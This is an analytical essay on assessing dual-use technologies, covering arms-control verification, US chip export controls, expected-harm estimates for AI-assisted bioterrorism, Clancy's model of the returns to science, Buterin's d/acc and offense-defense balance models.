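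Spacecraft became harder to classify as dangerous or safe as they became more versatile. Early satellites did a few specialized jobs, but later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it. The Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Americans insisted that it wasn't a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check.

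Dual use is therefore a matter of degree, and the degree changes over time. The study is less conclusive about causes. Vaynman and Volpe assigned the ratings themselves, and judged that 23 episodes strongly supported their theory, one moderately supported it, and five were neutral. Some of the ratings look flexible. Chemical technology and post-1953 biological technology both received scores of low military integration and high civilian integration, but Vaynman and Volpe put only the biological case in the dead zone. That fits what happened, since the chemical weapons treaty has intrusive inspections, but the scores alone don't explain the difference.

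Vaynman and Volpe predict that military AI will also fall into the dead zone, because any sign of its purpose would be hidden in its code and because armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. This is plausible, but they didn't test it with their data. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as stealth and propulsion, and much military AI fits that description.

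Vaynman and Volpe advise regulating behavior instead of capabilities for such technologies. Inspectors could then watch for prohibited acts without having to read anyone's code. Vaynman and Volpe admit that governments could respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a minor cyberattack, but it would work poorly for preventing a pandemic.

### When an outsider cannot check the use

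*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, applies distinguishability to AI. It draws on work by Alan Hickey, an analyst at OpenAI, who examines the problem in four parts of a model's development: its inputs, its capabilities, the tasks people give it, and the setting where they deploy it. Data, algorithms and computing power are useful for almost anything, so it is hard to infer a developer's purpose from them. People can also easily switch a highly capable model from one task to another. If Hickey is right, the uses of AI will become harder to separate as models improve.

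Kot argues that technical features explain only part of the problem. The United States worries much less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced computer chips than about China's technological rise. Kot also considers how much power a government has over private companies and how closely a country's civilian and military industries work together. Where the government has great power over companies and the two industries work closely together, a foreign government has little reason to believe that a civilian buyer will keep a technology out of military use.

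American export policy is Kot's case study. Since the 1990s, the United States had approved sales of dual-use goods to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen its military. Officials were judging uses, so they had to check the buyers. If they blacklisted one company, another could appear under a new name and import the same goods until someone caught it. As China's government drew companies and the military closer together, American officials lost confidence in the distinction between civilian and military uses. In October 2022 they restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to the whole country.

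The United States moved from judging how the chips would be used to judging their capability because it could no longer check the use. Other analysts have explained the 2022 controls as an attempt to hold back China's economy, and if they're right, the difficulty of checking may have been partly a pretext. Kot also warns that a single case can't show that the theory applies elsewhere. The case does show a serious drawback of judging the capability, since a country-wide restriction also blocks buyers who would have used the chips for peaceful purposes.

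### A rule for choosing the level

Judging uses gives the most precise verdict, but that verdict is no help if the use can change and nobody can stop it. A reasonable rule is to judge a project at the most specific level that someone can enforce. To enforce a use, someone must be able to notice when people depart from it and stop them before the harm becomes unacceptable.

That person doesn't have to control the users directly. A use is easier to control when it depends on a few companies that obey the law. A 2006 US law stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites. People could still get around it, but Sandberg credits the law with preventing the growth of a gambling market aimed at Americans. Shultz and colleagues propose a similar approach to nudification, with legal duties on app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars.

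Applied to the intrusion detector, the rule gives different answers for different decisions:

- If a company runs the detector on its own servers, knows its customers and can close an account within hours, it can judge the uses it permits. It should still allow for the misuse it will fail to notice.
- If it sells copies that customers run privately, it should judge the product. That includes every use a customer could make of it without altering it, such as testing malware.
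- If it publishes the underlying model for anyone to download, it should judge the capability, including whatever others could make the model do with a modest amount of further training.
- If a foundation is funding a new theory of how machines learn, it can only judge the body of knowledge, which will usually give it no good security reason for or against the grant.

Decision-makers often settle whether to judge a capability or its applications when they choose how to release it. A laboratory that keeps a model on its own servers can rely on its rules of use, which is one reason to restrict access to a capability. If it publishes the model, it permanently loses that control. Theft of the model has the same effect, so a laboratory with weak security should judge the capability even if it never plans to publish.

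The laboratory should also ask how long its control will last. If competitors are likely to release an equally capable model without restrictions in two years, the laboratory's rules will prevent misuse only until then. It can count those two years of protection as a benefit, but not permanent prevention.

When it's unclear whether anyone can restrict a technology to particular uses, the choice between judging the capability and judging its applications should depend on how much harm a mistake could cause. If a mistake would let a few criminals into a network before the developer closed their accounts, the developer can start by judging the applications and tighten the rules if they fail. If a mistake could start a pandemic, as with some AI tools for designing biological molecules, the developer should judge the capability from the beginning, even though this may delay some protective uses.

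## Estimating the net effect on risk

Once a laboratory or funder has settled what to judge, it can estimate how its decision would change total expected harm, which is the decision's net marginal effect. The way to test the dual-use objection is to attempt this estimate for a particular decision and see how much of it the evidence can support.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose one hazard, such as deliberate epidemics, and one measure of harm, such as deaths.
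2. Describe the baseline, meaning what would probably happen without the decision, including what other developers would do.
3. Choose a time horizon that runs until the decision stops making a difference.
4. Estimate the number of attempts per year (A), the chance that an attempt succeeds (S) and the harm from each success (H), both with the decision and without it. A × S × H is the expected harm per year.
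5. Add up the difference, counting only the years by which the decision brings the technology forward.

People often forget the last step. If someone else would have built the same tool three years later, the laboratory is responsible only for the good and bad effects of the tool arriving three years earlier.

Keeping A, S and H separate helps because the same technology can raise one and lower another. It also lets reviewers who disagree about the total find out which of the three numbers they dispute. A total in deaths is safer to act on than a ratio of protective to harmful progress, since the ratio can improve while deaths rise.

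### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory has an AI tool that helps biologists design vaccines quickly but would also give some help to people who want to start an epidemic. The laboratory must decide whether to release the tool now. If it holds the tool back, another developer will release a similar one in three years. All the figures here are invented.

Without the tool, someone attempts an attack once every 50 years on average, a quarter of attempts succeed, and a successful attack kills a million people. The expected harm is

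0.02 × 0.25 × 1,000,000 = 5,000 deaths a year.

The tool tempts more people to try, which raises A to 0.024, and makes them more competent, which raises S to 0.30. But once health services have deployed it, faster vaccines halve the number of deaths from an attack. The expected harm is then

0.024 × 0.30 × 500,000 = 3,600 deaths a year.

Successful attacks are now 44% more frequent, and yet expected deaths have fallen by 28%.

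Attackers can use the tool on the day of its release, however, while health services may still need factories and trained staff. During this deployment lag, H stays at a million and the expected harm is 7,200 deaths a year, which is worse than having no tool. Over the three years in question, the world without the release expects 15,000 deaths. The world with it expects the following:

| Deployment lag | Years at 7,200 deaths | Years at 3,600 deaths | Total | Effect of the release |
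|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 10,800 | 4,200 fewer deaths |
| One year | 1 | 2 | 14,400 | 600 fewer deaths |
| Two years | 2 | 1 | 18,000 | 3,000 more deaths |

Each year of lag replaces a year at 3,600 deaths with a year at 7,200, so it adds 3,600 deaths. The release saves 4,200 lives if there is no lag, so its net effect on deaths is zero when the lag is 4,200 ÷ 3,600, or about 1.17 years (14 months).

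The table assumes that health services will be ready on a fixed date whether or not the laboratory releases the tool, so a three-year wait would give them time to finish preparing. If they instead started preparing only when the tool appeared, waiting would postpone the lag by three years. Releasing early would then bring forward both the dangerous period and the safer one that follows it, and would save 4,200 lives however long the lag was. Before holding back a tool because defenders are slow, a laboratory therefore needs to know whether they would be any readier later.

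### Where the numbers can come from

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the baseline without AI from historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, then asking how AI changes each number. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did this for an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. He divided potential attackers by education and estimated, for each group, how many people could make a virus, how many of those the authorities or other defenses would stop, and how many would try.

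He then imagined that AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, raising the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who could make a virus as complex as influenza from about 1% to 11%. Righetti also assumed that the share of them who would try would double. Under these assumptions, the annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Eleven reviewers, including subject experts and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, put the increase in expected deaths at 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

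Righetti's figure of 12,000 extra deaths covers only the harm, and he assumed that nobody would add new safeguards. To estimate the net effect, a laboratory would still have to subtract any deaths that the same AI system prevented by helping with vaccines, diagnosis and detection.

Sometimes an experiment can replace a guess about S. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and the others also had AI models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median prediction among 77 forecasters was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without AI, and the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. Virologists'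 predictions were the least accurate.

After the forecasters saw these results and each other's predictions, their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak moved closer together. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2% a year. This small drop is reasonable because novices' lab skill is just one part of S. The trial also tested models from summer 2025, and later ones may help more.

Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants predicted that AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. Experts therefore underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test, even though they overestimated how much it would help a beginner do lab work. An evaluator who infers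 S from test scores alone could also overestimate that help.

### A full-scale estimate: Clancy on faster science

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) applies similar reasoning to science as a whole. Clancy, then a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether philanthropists should fund efforts to speed up science, given that faster progress in biology might also let small groups engineer new pandemics sooner. He calls the period after they gain that ability the "time of perils".

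He compares the world as it is with one where all science stops for a year. The pause somewhat reduces people's future income and health, but it also delays the time of perils by a year.

Clancy introduces the model with a parent whose child will be born just as the perils begin. Let d be the extra chance of dying in each perilous year, and U the value of a lifetime. Another year of science means another year of peril, which could kill the child and so prevent the grandchild from being born. The expected loss is 2dU. The benefits of science arrive slowly, so only the grandchild gets them. Clancy puts them at 0.125% of a lifetime's value from higher income and 0.261% from better health. The extra year of science is worth it if 2d is less than the sum of these, so d must be below about 0.2% a year.

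In the full model, the perils begin in 15 years, but the average person waits 74 years to benefit from today's science. Clancy allows 20 years for discoveries to become technologies and 54 for those technologies to spread around the world. This lag counts against science because an engineered virus could spread in weeks or months. The model also gives less weight to distant years, because Clancy assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much, perhaps because of AI, that past trends stop being a useful guide.

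To estimate the danger, Clancy used a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated threats to humanity. He converted their answers about engineered pandemics into an extra annual risk of death. The superforecasters' answers imply a risk of 0.0021%, equivalent to repeating the world's covid-19 deaths of 2021 once every 48 years. The 14 biosecurity experts' answers imply 0.0385%, or the same toll every two and a half years.

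One unit in the results below is the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000. Clancy ran two versions of the model. Health gains continue at a constant rate in the first and gradually shrink in the second, which he considers more realistic.

| Forecast of the danger | Value of a dollar of science, constant health gains | Value with shrinking health gains |
|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 331 | 69 |
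| Superforecasters | 326 | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 239 | 48 |

Science would stop being worth it at an extra annual risk of about 0.15% in the first version and 0.13% in the second. Even the experts' estimate, the higher of the two groups', is less than a third of either threshold. The groups' estimates differ by a factor of 18, but both imply that science is worth the risk. People can therefore sometimes tell whether a mixed technology does more good than harm without agreeing on the numbers.

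The answer can change once Clancy drops the assumption that a pandemic may kill many people but won't end civilization. A pandemic that caused human extinction would also destroy everything people might have enjoyed later. The experts' answers imply an annual extinction risk of about 0.023% during the perils. At that level, in the more realistic version, pausing science is better if the future beyond the current era is worth more than 95 years of the present world's welfare. Many people would say it's worth far more. With the superforecasters' figure of 0.00016%, the future would have to be worth about 19,000 such years for a pause to be better. The verdict on science therefore depends on how much weight future people deserve and on a very small probability, for which the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of more than 140.

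Two other assumptions favor faster science. The dangerous discoveries may already be in print, needing only AI to make them easy to use. A pause in science would then deprive people of its benefits without delaying the dangers. Faster science might also produce defenses sooner and so shorten the dangerous period. Clancy gives a 25% chance that the experts are right about the danger, a 50% chance that a pause could still delay it, and a 50% chance that faster science can't shorten the dangerous period. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

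He declines to weigh that 6% against the size of the loss, because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience. This leaves a gap in the argument, as he acknowledges, since a 6% chance of a large enough loss could outweigh everything else. He advises pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, except in unusually dangerous fields.

The 25% has also become harder to defend. Clancy trusted the superforecasters more partly because participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates, and partly because of scattered evidence about forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* has since scored the tournament's first 38 questions to resolve. The two groups were almost equally accurate, and accuracy had no clear relationship with beliefs about long-term risk. Superforecasters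 had especially underestimated progress in AI, giving a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with the experts' 8.6%. Giving the two groups equal weight would raise the result from 6% to 12.5%.

Clancy's result is also an average over all of science. A foundation can cite it in support of better peer review, which speeds up all research a little, but it is no reason to approve a particular experiment on a dangerous virus.

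### How estimates go wrong

An evaluator who forgets about competitors will overestimate both the benefit and the harm of a release. In the invented example, suppose a rival would release a similar tool in six months instead of three years. With no lag, the early release saves 700 lives instead of 4,200. With a two-year lag, it causes 1,100 additional deaths instead of 3,000. An estimate probably has this fault if it doesn't give a date by which someone else would have done the same thing.

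*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a freely downloadable model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. Most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with those alternatives. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against comparing each new model only with models already available. If ten releases each raise the risk by 10% over the one before, each increase looks minor, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. Developers can guard against this by also comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with an internet search alone.

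Any baseline in biology is uncertain. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) pointed to unreliable biological data and the role of unwritten skill in laboratory work, both of which make it hard to measure how much AI adds.

**Indirect effects.** A × S × H covers only one hazard, but a decision can affect others. The hypothetical vaccine tool would presumably also save lives in natural outbreaks. With a two-year lag, health services have the tool for only one of the three years, so it would need to prevent 3,000 deaths from natural outbreaks in that year to make up for the extra deaths from attacks. That number may or may not be realistic. An evaluator who leaves out deaths from natural outbreaks, though, answers a narrower question than the laboratory asked.

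People also respond to new dangers, so an estimate that assumes only attackers will change their behavior is probably incomplete. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of biosecurity and biology experts, the median estimate of the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but fell back to 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies protected their models against misuse and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. An estimate should therefore reflect how likely governments and companies are to adopt such safeguards, since ignoring them could overstate the risk and taking them for granted could understate it.

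Some indirect effects take longer to appear. Clancy describes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which growth makes each year more dangerous but also makes societies rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth can then lower the total risk by shortening the dangerous stage. An evaluator who looked only at the next decade would see the added danger and miss the later gain.

There is no long record of engineered pandemics from which to estimate the risk. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific studied research on viruses that could cause a pandemic, and put the chance that an accident in an American laboratory would start a pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1% a year. The top of this range is 50 times the bottom. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles both ends to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies them by four on the assumption that a quarter of such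 research happens in the United States. These adjustments raise the estimate eightfold without any new observations of accidents. They may be correct, but readers should be able to see them and try other values.

Thin data also makes the middle of a range misleading. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be 100, 2,000 or 36,000 deaths a year. The middle value is 2,000, but the expected harm is the average, 12,700. Righetti's 2,000 and 14,000 are also middle values, and their 90% ranges extend to 35,000 and 305,000. A funder who read only the central figures would underestimate how much of the expected harm comes from unlikely, very bad cases.

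**Interested evaluators.** In 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread easily between mammals. The researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby later used records of laboratory infections to estimate the risk of such work. They arrived at between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year, according to *Gain-of-Function Research*. Fouchier used the same data but allowed for his own laboratory's special precautions, and concluded that an accident there would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years.

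Fouchier's precautions may well have made the work much safer. But a figure that small is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it, and the chance that he overlooked something is surely greater than one in 33 billion. Critics can have a stake in the answer too, and Lipsitch had already argued in print against experiments of this kind. An estimate is probably biased if every doubtful choice in it favors the same side.

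It helps to publish the inputs to an estimate and to have someone with no stake in the answer redo it. Righetti put his model online so that readers can enter their own figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports testing one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he was sent, along with the reasons given for them. A funder could test its own reviewers the same way to see whether they are checking the estimates or just agreeing with them.

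None of this makes an estimate neutral. Rozell (2020) argues in *Dangerous Science* that value judgments run throughout risk assessment, often without the analyst noticing. A formal risk-benefit analysis, commissioned to help settle the dispute over the bird flu experiments, failed to do so. Rozell concludes that such assessments shouldn't serve as decision rules, and that researchers should use them to find safer designs. That goes a little too far for a funder who must say yes or no soon, but it is good advice for anyone who still has time to change the project.

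### When the range includes zero

Suppose that the laboratory in the invented example can't tell whether the deployment lag will be nothing, one year or two years. The release might then save 4,200 lives or lead to 3,000 additional deaths. This range is useful because it shows that the evidence doesn't yet settle whether the release would raise or lower risk, and that the answer depends on the deployment lag. Reporting only the middle value of 600 lives saved would leave this out. Not knowing the direction of the effect is also different from expecting no effect, since the release could change the number of deaths by thousands either way.

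The laboratory's next step is to look for good reason to believe that the lag is shorter or longer than 14 months. It doesn't need an exact figure, and it might learn enough by asking a few health ministries about their factories. In Clancy's case the deciding input is the risk of extinction, which is much harder to investigate, and some ranges will stay wide no matter how much anyone spends on research.

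The laboratory could also delay release until health services are ready. If the three possible lags are equally likely, waiting saves an average of 2,800 lives (4,200, 2,800 or 1,400, depending on how long health services take), compared with 600 if the laboratory releases the tool now. Waiting can't lead to more deaths than never releasing the tool, because attackers never have it while health services are unprepared. This plan works only if the laboratory can tell when health services are ready and can keep the tool secure until then. If a rival releases a similar tool first, some or all of the benefit of waiting is lost.

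For research, there may be a safer way to learn the same thing. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, take a rule from the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. Researchers should run an experiment that endangers human life only if its humanitarian benefits are large enough to offset the risk and can't be achieved by safer means. A project whose estimated range of net effects includes zero hasn't met the first condition. Under the second, its sponsors can look for another experiment with most of the benefit and less of the danger.

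If no safer version exists and more study won't narrow the range of estimates, the choice should again depend on how much harm a mistake could cause and whether anyone could reverse that harm. A funder should refuse a project that might start a pandemic, even if the average estimate looks slightly favorable, because that average rests on guesses about rare events. The funder will also have other applicants, some with projects that reduce risk across the whole range of estimates.

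## Finding technologies that help defenders more

A funder who wants projects that reduce risk across the whole range of estimates can start with asymmetric defenses, which help defenders much more than attackers even when both have them. People who answer the dual-use objection this way accept that attackers will get the technology too. If defenders clearly gain more once everyone has it, the funder doesn't have to keep the technology secret or trust anyone to enforce rules about its use.

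### Buterin's criterion

The best-known version of this answer comes from Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain. He calls his program "d/acc", where "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he recommends building tools that are "more effective when used to build and to protect than when used to destroy". He wants technology to keep people safe whether or not the people or AIs in charge are good.

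In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, Buterin gave the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped protect it when the Nazis had it surrounded. He hopes technology can give other places similar protection, so that fewer people have to conquer or be conquered, as people did on the open Mongolian steppe. He also has a political reason for favoring defense. Where attacking is easy, someone can offer to protect everyone else and then stay in power permanently.

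Buterin is wary of defensive weapons, even though this might seem to be an argument for them. He told 80,000 Hours that Ukraine, without a navy, had cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, and that making every island impossible to attack might be good. But he added that someone who starts working on military technology because of the war in Ukraine may find, a year later, that "something completely different is happening in Gaza". He is very skeptical of choosing one country and trusting it to remain both good and dominant. He had made the same point in his original 2023 essay, where, according to the crypto news site Unchained, he wrote that supporting military technology means believing that the dominant power will reliably be "one of the good guys".

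The Ukrainian commentary *The Shield Must Be Cheaper Than the Sword* (ZN.UA, 2026) mostly supports Buterin but objects that he treats offense and defense as properties of the hardware. An interceptor drone that costs a few thousand dollars can destroy a missile worth a million, which looks like an ideal asymmetric defense, but the software that steers it toward an incoming drone also guides a strike drone toward a column of vehicles. The commentary concludes that the law should govern how people use such technology. A funder can also respond by judging the whole device separately from its software. An interceptor that can only hit things in the air might meet Buterin's criterion even if its software doesn't, but someone who pays for the software has helped to build both interceptors and strike drones.

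Buterin found one criticism of his original essay especially compelling. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, there may not be time to build technologies that favor defenders, so governments must also slow the dangerous technology. He now supports making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that proves too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. He considers both measures stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

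### Four questions to ask about a defense

Buterin's criterion leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever applies it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the problem of steering the offense-defense balance toward safety as unsolved. Four questions make the criterion easier to use:

1. Does the technology work without identifying the attacker? An air filter removes a virus whether it came from a terrorist or a bat. A system for stopping dangerous people works only if someone correctly decides who is dangerous, and that someone may be the aggressor.
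2. What does an attacker gain by owning it? A burglar gains little from owning a good lock, but a lot from owning a tool that finds weak ones.
3. Can every likely victim afford it? If only rich hospitals can protect themselves, a gang can attack poor ones instead, and the number of attacks may not fall at all.
4. Does it free an aggressor from retaliation or blowback? People sometimes hold back from an attack because the victim could strike back, or because the weapon could also harm them. A defense can remove either fear.

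Blowback is the easiest of these problems to overlook, because the technology may be harmless on its own. Nielsen mentions reports of invaders who deliberately infected native populations with smallpox, relying on their own side's immunity. That immunity hurt no one directly, but it made the disease usable as a weapon.

### Missile shields and second-strike forces

In the 1980s, President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative to shield the United States from long-range nuclear missiles. A missile shield does well on two of the questions. It can destroy an incoming missile without anyone having to decide who is in the right, and an aggressor can't use it to destroy a city. It does worse on cost. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how the initiative failed to produce an impermeable defense despite significant investment.

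The most serious problem is how a shield would affect retaliation. Nielsen explains that many analysts argued it would make the United States less vulnerable to a Soviet counterattack, and therefore more able and likely to strike first.

Suppose a country has 200 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at, and its rival has 1,000 missiles. If the rival launches all of them, the interceptors stop about 160 and about 840 get through. The country is hardly any safer than it would be without a shield.

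Now suppose the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's missiles on the ground. It can fire two interceptors at each of the remaining 100. A missile has a 20% chance of surviving each interceptor, so it has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of surviving both, and about four missiles get through. The shield therefore stops 96% of the retaliation, compared with 16% of a first strike by the rival.

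A shield that can stop a weakened retaliation but not a full attack is worth most to its owner if the owner attacks first. The rival can work this out too, which gives it a reason to attack before the shield is ready. If every country had a perfect shield, this danger would not arise, because nobody could gain by firing first.

A second-strike force is almost the reverse. It consists of nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, so that their owner could still retaliate if it knew who had attacked. It would give an aggressor weapons that can destroy cities, and most countries can't afford one. But it also makes retaliation harder to escape, and people who call it defensive argue that its purpose is to discourage others from using nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks whether the force counts as defensive may depend on the owner's institutions and military doctrine,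 its relations with other countries, and how easily it could use the same weapons to strike first.

A second-strike force might prevent a nuclear war and still not be an asymmetric defense. It protects people by threatening others, and hardly anyone would want every country and armed group to have one. The four questions identify only technologies that are safe to spread widely, so they miss some that reduce risk. A funder also shouldn't add up the answers into a score. The missile shield has good answers to two of the questions, but its effect on retaliation could still make war more likely.

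### Why a little defense can be worse than a lot

The answers can also change with how much both sides spend. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. It gives the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good because invaders can go around it, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, apparently partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

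Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. As both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later.

In the cyberattack model, a piece of software has N flaws. The attacker searches for flaws to exploit and the defender for flaws to repair, so the attacker can only use those that the defender has missed. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and the two sides search independently. If the attacker spends A units and the defender D, with neither spending more than N, the expected number of usable flaws is

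A × (N − D) / N.

A is the number of flaws that the attacker finds, and (N − D) / N is the share that the defender misses. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
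| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

The attacker gains if both sides double their effort from one unit to two, but is left with no flaws to exploit if they double it from five to ten. At low effort the two sides rarely find the same flaws, but a defender who keeps searching eventually finds them all.

A bank and a small clinic can therefore use the same security tool with opposite results. The bank may have the money to search enough to reach the bottom of the table, while the clinic stays near the top and faces attackers who have also improved. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organizations with few resources for security, draws on this model.

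Among other simplifications, the model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws, although real software changes all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defenders would clearly have the advantage in the long run only if they could find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear. But defenders benefit from the start if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

More spending doesn't always favor the defender in the end. The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover every route of attack, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defense, where interceptors would get in each other's way. They use a standard model in which the defender aims the same number of interceptors at every missile. The expected number of hits is

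Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A),

where A is the number of missiles, D is the number of interceptors, P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and Q is the chance that a surviving missile hits its target. Their example is a ship under attack, but the arithmetic also applies to the invented shield. If every surviving missile hits, 100 missiles against 200 interceptors produce four hits. If both sides double their forces, there are eight.

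A foundation that pays for the first part of a defense should therefore ask how much coverage the defense needs to work, and who will pay for the rest. Otherwise its money may raise both sides' effort from one unit to two.

Getting partway to a safer world may not help, for a separate reason. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they then need expensive arsenals to deter each other and any war is large. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. A technology that reduced a large offensive advantage to a moderate one could therefore leave both states worse off. This is a theoretical result about states, and there is little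 reason to think it applies to hospitals and criminal gangs.

### When a defense moves the danger elsewhere

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1*, a 2026 essay from The Course Correct, argues that people who want to speed up defensive technology overlook how much the balance varies between conflicts. The author uses three invented countries to show what can go wrong.

Nationplace is mountainous, so Countryland would have to spend three times as much to seize half of it as Nationplace would spend to stop the attack. This 3:1 balance favors defense. But if Countryland wanted all of Nationplace, the balance would be only 1:1, because Nationplace's small population couldn't defend everything. A modest improvement in Nationplace's defenses against the smaller attack might therefore tempt Countryland to try the larger one.

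In the other direction, Countryland is so exposed that Nationplace could seize half of it for a sixth of what Countryland would have to spend on defense. That balance is 1:6. The essay combines the two by multiplying them, a method it credits to Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*:

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2, or 1:2.

The combined balance favors attack, even though Countryland's own attack would be expensive. The author concludes that both countries would rather attack than defend, but a product below one only means that attacking is cheaper than defending for at least one of them. Suppose that Nationplace would spend $1 billion on either an attack or a defense. Countryland would then need $3 billion to attack and $6 billion to defend itself, so attacking is cheaper for Countryland. Nationplace would spend the same either way, so it has no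 financial reason to attack, although it might do so out of fear that Countryland will.

Next, Countryland builds a wall, which makes Nationplace's attack more expensive and improves the 1:6 balance to 1:1. (The essay calls Nationplace the defender here, but it is the attacker.) The combined balance is now 3:1 × 1:1 = 3:1, which favors defense.

The third country, Stateground, has a secret stockpile of a contagious biological weapon. It has never used the weapon against Countryland because the disease might spread back to its own people. Countryland's wall would now keep the disease in, and the combined balance between these two countries falls to perhaps 1:50. The author suggests averaging the two combined balances with a geometric mean, which is the square root of their product:

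√(3 × 1/50) = √0.06 ≈ 0.245, or about 1:4.

On this measure, Countryland has built a wall and ended up in a world that favors attack.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the method of averaging. The ordinary mean of 3 and 0.02 is about 1.5, which favors defense. The essay also gives no combined balance between Countryland and Stateground before the wall, so there is nothing to compare the 1:4 with. Since the balance with Nationplace started at 1:2, the wall makes the geometric mean worse only if the balance with Stateground was originally better than about 1:8. The story suggests that it was but doesn't establish it.

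The author says it is an open question how to combine balances across a whole system, and mentions weighting each conflict by the harm it would do. That approach is better for a funder, because a secure border with one neighbor doesn't compensate for a plague from another. The funder can estimate the expected harm from each conflict and add up the estimates, without averaging any ratios.

An invented case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. This one depends on a wall that stops germs. The author concedes that the problem might disappear if many people still crossed the border, or if Countryland allied with Stateground.

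A real case follows the same logic, though. According to Winston Churchill, Germany's foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France couldn't enter German territory, and would change their foreign policies. Germany couldn't use the forts to invade anyone, but they would make it harder for France to punish Germany for attacking another country.

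The essay also concedes that when a lone terrorist might release a pathogen, it makes sense to treat the "good guys" as always being the defenders, which leaves only one balance to improve. A terrorist has no territory for a government to invade, and won't start an arms race because the government has bought better protection. The author doesn't extend this concession to well-resourced terrorist groups or to AI systems that have escaped human control, since governments might want to attack either first.

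A funder should therefore list the attackers the defense is likely to face, then answer the four questions separately for each. The 200 interceptors in the earlier example would be an excellent defense against a terrorist group with one stolen missile, but they would still give a rival with 1,000 missiles a reason to strike first.

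## Giving defenders a capability first: AI that finds software flaws

An AI system that finds software flaws gives attackers and defenders the same list of weaknesses when they run it on the same program, so it is not an asymmetric defense. Nobody can classify it as dangerous or risk-reducing by looking at what it does, which makes it the clearest test of the dual-use objection.

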